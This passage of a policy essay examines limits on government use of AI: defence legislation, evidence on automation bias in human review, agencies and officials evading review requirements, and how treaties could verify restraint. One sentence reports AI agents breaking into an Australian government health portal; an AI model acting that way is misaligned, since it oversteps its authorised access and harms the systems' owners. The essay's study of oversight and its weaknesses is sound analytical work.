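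The opposite objection is that a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law is out of date. If an agency may lawfully buy phone-location records from data brokers, for instance, it could use AI to turn them into a file on nearly everyone in the country without breaking any rule. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Pentagon nominees at a hearing that Congress had given them "really no law" on AI. Congress is entitled not to legislate, but that reply would be more convincing if it had considered such uses and decided to allow them. Still, the gap in the law is a reason for Congress to act, and it does not make a company the right body to write the rule.

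### The AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act of 2026 on 17 March, partly in response to the dispute. The bill would restrict the Defense Department in three areas.

**Surveillance.** The department could not use AI to monitor or target people or groups in the United States without an individualised legal basis, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). In the example of the ten protests, the unit would need a legal reason to look at each person, and being near a protest would presumably not be enough. This is stricter than "all lawful uses", which allows bulk analysis unless another law forbids it.

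The bill would prohibit using autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", in the wording quoted by Responsible Statecraft. The Secretary of Defense could waive the prohibition, but only personally and in writing. The department would also have to give unclassified notice within a short period, though it could put the important details in a classified annex. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes this clause as a ban on killing "without human authorization". That is stricter than the quoted text, since "human judgment" need not mean approving each killing.

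AI could not be used to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the international pledges on nuclear launch, this limit covers only the final step.

The phrase about human judgment comes from the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a special review for some weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Because the directive is internal policy, the department can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Slotkin's bill would remove that freedom and make the secretary answer personally for exceptions, but it would do less to settle what human judgment means.

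### What became of it in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, so the act is the obvious place for such rules. Slotkin expected the Senate Armed Services Committee to include her bill in its draft for 2027, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The committee's draft, finished on 10 June, covers the same three areas but mostly follows a different bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

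The draft covers weapons in more detail than the directive does. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must keep records of how it selected targets. Those records could show afterwards whether a person actually made the decision, evidence that is usually missing in cases of de facto delegation. The Pentagon's testing office would check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, and a central database would collect failures and near misses. But the administration has proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, and the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

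None of this is law yet. A July vote to open debate on the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version 216 to 212. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not pass a final version by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Reed, who co-wrote the model for the Senate text, would then be in line to chair the committee that drafts the next bill.

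### What carries over to civilian policy

A company could write a similar term for civilian work, such as a ban on ministries using its model to choose spending cuts unless an official sets the criteria. Breaches would be even harder to detect. Mass surveillance needs data on a great many people, which leaves traces, but a budget official can paste a list of programmes into a chatbot in a minute. The company would also need to see inside the ministry to judge whether the official had really set the criteria.

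The government's means of retaliation can be applied more easily outside the military. Trump's order reached agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic, and the statute that the D.C. Circuit interpreted is not confined to the military. A supplier that relies on federal contracts would have to weigh any new restriction against the risk of exclusion. Anthropic could afford the loss better than most, since investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November.

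Anthropic's refusal made the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use public, and within three weeks of the break a senator had introduced a bill on it. A civilian supplier asked to remove a limit on AI in budgeting or rulemaking might achieve something similar by refusing and saying why. Legislators would then at least know what the government wanted to do.

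## Whether human review restrains reliance on AI

The most common limit in the seven cases is human review, which requires that a person examine an AI output and have the power to change it. Anthropic wanted people to control lethal weapons, nuclear-armed states promise human review for launch orders, and the EU's AI Act will require trained overseers for high-risk systems. Lawmakers expect reviewers to catch the system's mistakes and decide for themselves. Most of the evidence suggests that reviewers catch some mistakes, miss many and add new ones, although some ways of organising review work much better than others.

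### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information instead of depending on the system.

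Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. The main reason is automation bias, which leads people to fail to act when the system gives no alert (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

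Officials who do overrule a system often make the decision worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

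Green's second objection is that a promise of review can legitimise a system that nobody would trust on its own. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so it is useless if it is not allowed to change any.

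Human review also shifts blame from the people who choose an AI system to the people who check its output. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. He and the suppliers had decided that officers should use the system, though he had himself said it was wrong 96% of the time.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green would make an agency justify the system before anyone uses it. The agency would first ask whether the use would be unacceptable even with a highly accurate system, as Green believes police use of facial recognition is. It would then assess how much discretion the decision needs and use open, rigorous tests to judge how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little discretion and the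 algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. In other cases, the agency could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that people decide better with it, and it would have to keep monitoring how they decide.

The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's model for local governments is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the notice-and-comment procedure that already applies to US regulations.

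Green's proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose a system instead of the caseworker who uses it. He designed it for individual decisions, and its first stage is harder to apply to a budget, which has no agreed right answer to test against. The framework would still give a useful default, because choosing which programmes to close takes a great deal of discretion and ministers would have to show some benefit before introducing an algorithm. The approval stage is weaker where the governing party controls the approving body.

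### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Green wrote before governments had taken up language models, but recent experiments mostly support his doubts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, but most of the advice they rejected was correct. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Accepting every recommendation would have raised their accuracy by at least 11 percentage points.

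The participants overrode wrong advice more often than correct advice. In one version of the task, they overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice and about 32% of the correct advice. In another, they overrode 35.4% and about 23%. People disagreed with the AI more often in the first version, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. A manager who orders staff to overrule the system more often may likewise get more disagreement without better judgment.

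*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human check should be most valuable. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When people saw its two candidate answers, their accuracy rose well above the unaided level on the items the model got right, but did not improve significantly on those it got wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

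The results were better in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which people answered questions with AI teammates. People working alone got slightly more than a third right. The teams got 81.7% right, more than the roughly 75% they would have scored by always taking the answer of the best AI on the team for each question. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI responses, so the people seem to have helped mainly by choosing between the two. An official with two conflicting AI assessments of a grant at least has a reason to open the file, but she would have no such reason if both systems made the same mistake.

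Reliance may also grow with use. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own experiments, in which tools that gave direct answers led to greater reliance over time than tools that helped people think a question through. When a direct-answer tool later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A short trial may therefore make a review process look safer than it will be after a year.

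Few of these experiments involved officials. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) is an exception, comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group had a more accurate view of what AI could do and was less prone to automation bias, differences the study links to training in decision-making and in AI. But the academy also selects the people it trains, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training. The study also warns that eliminating automation bias does not eliminate algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

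### When review works better

What reviewers are shown can affect whether they rely on AI when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims about which the model was unsure. Some forms of assistance greatly improved their accuracy when the model was right but reduced it when the model was wrong, so overall accuracy did not rise. Other participants saw only search results and the evidence the AI had gathered. Their accuracy rose from 61.5% without help to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right, and was no lower than without help when the verdict was wrong.

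A benefits office could apply this by having its software find the applicant's payslips and the relevant rule without displaying a recommendation such as "refuse". The caseworker would still have to read them, so this would save less time than a recommendation would. Some evidence suggests that caseworkers benefit from this kind of help. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to US food benefits, cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

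The order of work also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining a person's independent judgment with the AI's gave more accurate results than showing the person the AI's advice. An agency could have an official and a system assess each file separately, then send disagreements to a second official. Green also sees promise in having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, but he doubts any design will remove the problem entirely.

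The tasks in these experiments all had right answers, unlike a budget. A minister choosing between spending cuts may also be reviewing a list from the model that omits the option she would have preferred. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, studied this risk in business decisions by comparing an open-weight model before and after alignment training, in which a developer teaches a model values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model was much less able to adjust its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Park's scenarios did not involve governments, but a ministry that buys a commercial model would inherit similar limits without knowing what they are. If officials proposed their own options before consulting the model, the minister could compare the two lists.

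### What it costs to check 1,400 files

Suppose an agency has 1,400 files, about as many as the humanities grants that DOGE cancelled, and an AI system recommends a decision on each. At ten minutes a file, a full review takes about 233 hours, or nearly six weeks for one official working full time. In the table, the system is wrong about 140 files. That number and the shares of errors caught are illustrative and do not come from any study.

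| Time per file | Total time | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 47 hours | 10% | 14 | 126 |
| 10 minutes | 233 hours | 40% | 56 | 84 |
| 30 minutes | 700 hours | 70% | 98 | 42 |

On these assumptions, lengthening the review of each file from two minutes to ten takes about four and a half hours for each additional error caught. Going from ten minutes to thirty takes about eleven hours per additional error. An agency under pressure to save money will be tempted to stop at two minutes, because it can then truthfully claim that a person reviewed every file, even though 90% of the errors remain.

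The table also leaves out the mistakes that reviewers add. If the official who spends ten minutes per file wrongly overturns 5% of the 1,260 correct recommendations, she creates 63 new errors. With the 84 she missed, that makes 147 errors, seven more than with no review. More time would not necessarily help unless she also got better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

The agency could instead spend the same 233 hours reviewing a third of the files, at thirty minutes each. This would work well if most of the errors were in that third. If the system can estimate its confidence in each decision, those estimates may help reviewers find the errors, but they will not flag errors made with high confidence.

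### Homeland Security's human reviewers

Agencies can also use human review to avoid other safeguards. Under M-25-21, an agency can avoid the high-impact label by arguing that an AI output is not a principal basis for a decision because a person checks it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was already using this argument under the Biden administration's rules. It first presumed that all AI related to immigration affected people's rights, but later withdrew that label from many tools, according to Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*. In many cases its reason appeared to be that a human reviewed the output.

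In January 2026 DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department explained that the tool only supported a decision. It later moved a few more tools into this group. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had disclosed about managing the risks. DHS also moved one airport-screening tool into the high-impact category.

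The dispute is clearest over the surveillance towers on the border. Their software picks out people, vehicles and animals in camera images and alerts agents. DHS maintains that the AI "merely alerts" them. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at Democracy Forward, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This argument is persuasive because agents can dismiss a false alert but cannot review the people the software failed to flag.

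Froude also goes too far in arguing that nobody can judge an AI output independently after seeing it. An output can influence an official without being a principal basis for her decision, and people in the experiments did reject a fair amount of advice. DHS has a better case when a tool's output is only tidied-up addresses, as it says of ELITE, an app for immigration officers. But an address can determine whose door the officers knock on, and Just Security points out that "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one.

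Kupor's test for federal hiring is stricter than DHS's reading of the same phrase. Under the test, a review does not count if officials approve AI outputs without examining the underlying record. DHS does not have to follow the test for border towers. If it did, it would need records showing that agents had reached their own judgment.

### Too few people to review

An agency may also lack the staff to carry out the review it claims to do. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had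 analysed its networks, managed the risks well and kept monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and favoured keeping people involved.

Rojas was talking about IT and security, so his remarks are not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions on food benefits or farm payments. His conditions also suit a network, where staff can cut off a misbehaving agent, better than they suit benefit decisions, where a family may already have gone a month without food benefits. But the shortage he described affects any office that relies on review. If the office with 1,400 files loses half its reviewers, it must take twice as long, halve the time per file or leave some files unchecked. A law that requires review without setting staffing levels lets the office choose whichever is easiest.

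### Signs of real review

Time per file is the easiest sign of careful review to measure. An official who approves 200 recommendations in an hour has spent an average of 18 seconds on each and cannot have read much. A longer time proves less, because she can leave a file open while she does something else, and if her agency sets a ten-minute minimum, staff may learn to wait it out. Records of which documents she opened are harder to fake, but she can open a document without reading it.

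Override rates alone don't show whether officials are exercising their own judgment. European guidance that Green reviewed treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. This sign has the same weaknesses as the SCHUFA reasoning, because careful officials will often agree with an accurate system, and others can overrule it occasionally to appear independent. Overrides can also be wrong, as about two-thirds of them were in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. A better check is to have an independent team decide a random sample of files without seeing the AI's output, then use those decisions to compare how often officials overrode good and bad advice.

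An agency can test its reviewers directly by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to their queue, counting how many they catch, and removing the rest before they affect anyone. An agency that wanted to pass easily could plant absurd errors, such as a pension for a six-year-old, or warn staff before a test. The errors should therefore resemble the system's real ones, and someone outside the office should choose them. Testing also needs to continue after staff have become used to the tool, because Spatola's experiments suggest that their vigilance falls then.

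The best evidence may be reasons that an official writes down before she sees the AI's output. Comparing them with her final decision shows how often the AI changed her mind and whether the change was right. *Beyond AI advice* measures reliance in a similar way. It takes cases in which a person's first decision differed from the AI's and counts how often the person then accepted correct and incorrect advice. Kupor asks for something weaker, that the file include the selecting official's independent conclusion and that the rationale cite specific application material. An official could satisfy that by asking the AI for the citations.

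Officials can also evade a requirement to write down their reasons before seeing the AI's answer. A hurried official may write "meets the criteria" in every file, or ask a different chatbot for the view she is meant to form herself. For a policy decision, the equivalent safeguard is a dated note in which the minister sets out her criteria before anyone runs the model. She could still have an adviser try the model privately and then write criteria that fit its output. An auditor would have a chance of discovering this only if the ministry kept every prompt, including those from the trial runs.

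## Whether states could bind and check one another by treaty

A government can fairly easily evade a rule on human review if it also judges its own compliance. Other governments might judge it more strictly if a treaty let them check and they cared about the result. The first legally binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

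### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention covers AI systems that public authorities use, directly or through contractors, if the systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States that join must make this use transparent, oversee it, assess its risks and hold someone accountable for harm. They must also document any system that could significantly affect human rights, in enough detail for the people affected to contest decisions and complain to an authority. For private companies that aren't acting for public authorities, a state can apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the same duties, Ukraine will take other measures and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention doesn't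 cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The convention is not confined to individual decisions, but it demands very little of the people who make policy. If a cabinet let a language model choose which benefits to cut, the cabinet would be a public authority and the cuts could affect people's rights. Article 5, which comes closest to covering this case, requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. But each state chooses its own measures, and none of the articles requires a minister to set the model's criteria or read its list of cuts. The right to complain also depends on an effect on someone's human rights, which is easier to show for one refused claim than for a national budget.

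The convention's enforcement is weak too. Each state must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to carry out the convention. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it cannot fine a state or annul a decision. The convention has no court of its own, and states are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The European Court of Human Rights enforces a different treaty, although its judges could take this one into account. In practice, a claimant would depend on the independent oversight bodies that each state must provide at home.

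The convention is also not yet in force. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), while its Constitutional Court was still considering the Diella case. Only the EU has ratified the convention, at a meeting in Moldova a month earlier, according to a separate Council of Europe notice (2026). The convention takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to a release on alainberset.ch, the website of the Council's secretary general. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including three from members. The Dutch database showed none of these by late October. If all four came in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

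China, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. The United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2024, but a signature obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose before it decides whether to ratify. Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions the following year. American ratification looks unlikely under President Trump, who in November 2026 declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

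### The fear of falling behind

Governments often resist limits on AI because they expect a rival to ignore the limits and gain an advantage. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between restraint, in which people make the important decisions, and heavy reliance on AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how well each state does.

| | B restrains | B relies on AI |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
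| A relies on AI | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state B limits its use of AI, state A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by relying on AI. If B relies on AI, A gets 1 point by limiting its use and 2 by relying on it. Either way, A gets one point more by relying on AI, and the same holds for B. Both therefore rely on AI and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had limited their use. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

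A treaty can change the choice by penalizing breaches. Let *p* be the chance of detecting a breach and *F* the penalty, measured in the same points. If B keeps the treaty, A gets 3 by keeping it too and, on average, 4 − *pF* by cheating. Restraint holds if 3 ≥ 4 − *pF*, which means *pF* ≥ 1. A penalty of 2 is enough only if inspectors detect a breach at least half the time. If they detect one breach in ten, the penalty has to be at least 10, more than three times the 3 points each state gets from mutual restraint.

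False accusations raise the required penalty further. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability *q*, restraint also carries a risk of punishment, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1. If inspectors catch half of real breaches but also accuse honest states a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 4 instead of 2.

It is also unclear who would impose the penalty. The most plausible punishment is that B starts relying on AI too. A then gets 2 a year instead of 3, so two years of this would be a penalty of 2. But B loses just as much as A does, and may prefer to overlook the breach.

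The table assumes that heavy reliance on AI makes a state stronger. Suppose it also lowers that state's payoff by 2 points, because ministers act on faulty advice and officials lose the expertise to notice. Relying alone now yields 2 instead of 4, and if both states rely on AI, each gets 0. Restraint is then better for A whatever B does, by 3 to 2 if B restrains and by 1 to 0 if B does not, so A needs no treaty to restrain itself. A smaller harm, *h*, would still make a treaty easier to enforce. Restraint holds when *pF* + *h* ≥ 1, so with a harm of 0.5 and a penalty of 2, inspectors would need to detect only a quarter of breaches.

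### Which decisions fit which version

Battlefield decisions fit the original table best, because an army that reacts faster gains at its enemy's expense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has for this reason sought to use AI to speed up its decisions. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people.

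In most domestic policy, a government that uses AI badly mainly harms its own country. If a health ministry lets a language model close the wrong clinics, its own patients suffer and no rival gains much. In trade policy and sanctions, AI can bring both an advantage over rivals and harm at home. A government that uses it to find a rival's most vulnerable imports may win a negotiation, but if the analysis is wrong, the tariffs will hurt its own manufacturers.

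However, a minister's interests can differ from those of the country as a whole. If she cuts a budget quickly, she may get the credit now, while the harm falls on patients and appears after she has left office. She may then act as if the first table applied, even though the country would do better with restraint. A treaty does little about this, because the other government has no reason to protect those patients. Voters, courts and auditors at home have more reason to protect them.

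A government may also mistakenly believe that AI-drafted regulations make a country richer when they actually cause expensive errors, and so race other states to adopt them for no benefit. Published evidence of those errors would do more to change its mind than the threat of a penalty, which is one argument for states to share test results even when they cannot agree on limits.

### Why AI use is harder to verify than missiles

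Verification, or checking that another party is keeping an agreement, worked fairly well for long-range missiles. Missiles are large, made for one purpose, and few enough to count. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

A limit on AI in government would give inspectors little to count. The same data centre can forecast the weather and rank welfare programmes for closure. Other states might notice a very large training run from its chips and electricity use, but a trained model can rank 400 programmes in minutes on hardware that any ministry already has. An official can also use a commercial chatbot hosted in another country.

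Cabinet secrecy is the other obstacle. Ministers keep their discussions confidential so that they can argue freely, and a rival could exploit any disagreement it learned about. An inspector checking whether ministers had really deliberated would also learn what they had said. No government is likely to grant a rival that access to prove that its ministers, rather than software, had decided a budget.

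Domestic courts can partly address a similar problem by reviewing an agency's reasons and record, as they do for US regulations. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests comparable requirements for AI systems used in governance, with human sign-off on very large changes. But a state usually has to request records from its treaty partner, whereas a judge can order an agency to produce them.

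### What each kind of evidence would prove

A **sign-off record** shows that a named person approved a decision at a given time. A genuine record rules out a fully automated decision, but it doesn't show that the person read anything, so it is almost useless for detecting de facto delegation.

A **tamper-evident log** makes it hard to rewrite a record without detection. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing one entry changes every later hash. A government could deposit the latest hash with another state each week without revealing the log's contents. In a later dispute, the government could disclose the entries, and the other state could check that nobody had altered them. But the log would not show whether officials had also used a second system that kept no log. It would also require governments to keep their prompts, which the US Department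 of Transportation deletes after seven days.

A log would also allow sampling. Suppose a ministry logs 1,000 decisions a year and another state asks to see 20 at random. If officials had approved 50 of the 1,000 without examining them, the sample would include at least one of those nearly two-thirds of the time, above the one-half that a penalty of 2 requires. If there were only five such decisions, the chance would fall to about a tenth. Both figures assume that the ministry logged everything honestly and that a reader could recognise an unexamined decision from its entry. Such decisions are often impossible to recognise that way.

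Inspectors could visit a command centre, compare the installed software with what the state had declared, and watch operators try to overrule it in a drill. They would learn how the system worked on that day, but the state could change the settings after they left. Governments are also reluctant to demand intrusive inspections, perhaps because they might face them in return. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

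**Whistleblowers** could reveal what the other methods miss, such as a minister who has spent a year signing every list without reading it. Their evidence is strongest when documents support it, because a single witness may be mistaken or may be working for a rival's intelligence service. A treaty that depended on whistleblowers would also expose breaches in Washington more often than breaches in Beijing, because an American official can go to a journalist or a member of Congress at some risk to her career, while a Chinese official would risk far more.

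**Technical attestation** uses a secure part of a chip to sign a record of which software the chip ran. It could show that a drone ran its declared program and that the program would not fire without an operator's approval key, but not what an undeclared drone did or whether the operator looked at the target before using the key. Both sides would also have to trust the chip. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is ordering few American chips while it tries to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government would readily trust hardware that its rival had designed.

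An attested approval key, a log and occasional inspections could together provide decent evidence that a person had authorised each strike by a weapon. Applied to a budget, the same methods could show who signed it and perhaps which model the ministry used, but not whether the minister had thought about the cuts.

### More than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have been slow to agree even on autonomous weapons. They have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

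At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and negotiators spent hours of the last night disputing a few words, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). They finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

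The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) also reports her disappointment that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention. The agreement to keep talking creates no new restrictions, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) notes.

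The decision rule accounted for much of the difference. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where a majority is enough, 163 states had called for negotiations. But a General Assembly resolution is not binding, and consensus has the advantage that any rule that passes has the support of the countries with the most advanced weapons.

Defining the weapons to be limited is a separate problem. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) gives the usual description of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. That would include the automatic guns that warships have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, and few navies would give those up. A narrow definition avoids this problem but may cover nothing that anyone wants to build. In a 2018 position paper, China proposed a definition that covered only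 weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Before the November conference, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status undecided.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials argue states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the convention. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it separately after the same convention had produced only partial limits. They quickly got a full ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They did not want to be the side that restrained itself alone, which closely matches the reasoning in the original table.

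### What the United States and China have agreed

Two governments can agree without waiting for 126 others. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept US controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a "communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November.

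The White House called the dialogue between the two countries a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. The difference has had little practical effect so far because neither side's text imposes a duty that depends on the name.

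The main result since then is an oral understanding between Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the same interview he described the rule as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is much broader. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

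This understanding covers far more than the nuclear pledge of 2024, but only the pledge appeared in writing. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance. A general who approved a whole campaign and left each strike to software might comply. In terms of the two-state example, the agreement has no known chance of detecting a violation and no penalty for one. It could still help if both governments already believe that handing an operation to AI would hurt them.

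The incident channel is also unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal. A call could then persuade the other government that the break-in was not a deliberate attack.

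No report of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by 24 November. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such an exchange would be useful, but it concerns model safety, and the incident channel concerns accidents and attacks. Neither would require a ministry to disclose that it had adopted an AI-drafted budget without reading it.

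### Proposals for an international AI agency

Several writers have proposed an agency with powers of its own. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would oversee AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

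*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulation of AI met international standards, and members could refuse imports that involved AI from countries that failed. The proposal's penalty is more credible than those in most other proposals because access to foreign markets is valuable and members can withhold it themselves. The proposal does not cover military AI.

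Both proposals mainly concern how companies develop and sell AI. The IAEA can do its job because a bomb needs nuclear material that inspectors can measure. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for AI development, since training a leading model takes many of them. But inspectors would have nothing similar to measure when a minister uses a finished model, which would take far less computing power than any threshold. An agency could keep a dangerous model off the market, and so out of the ministry, but it could not tell whether the minister was following the advice of a permitted one.

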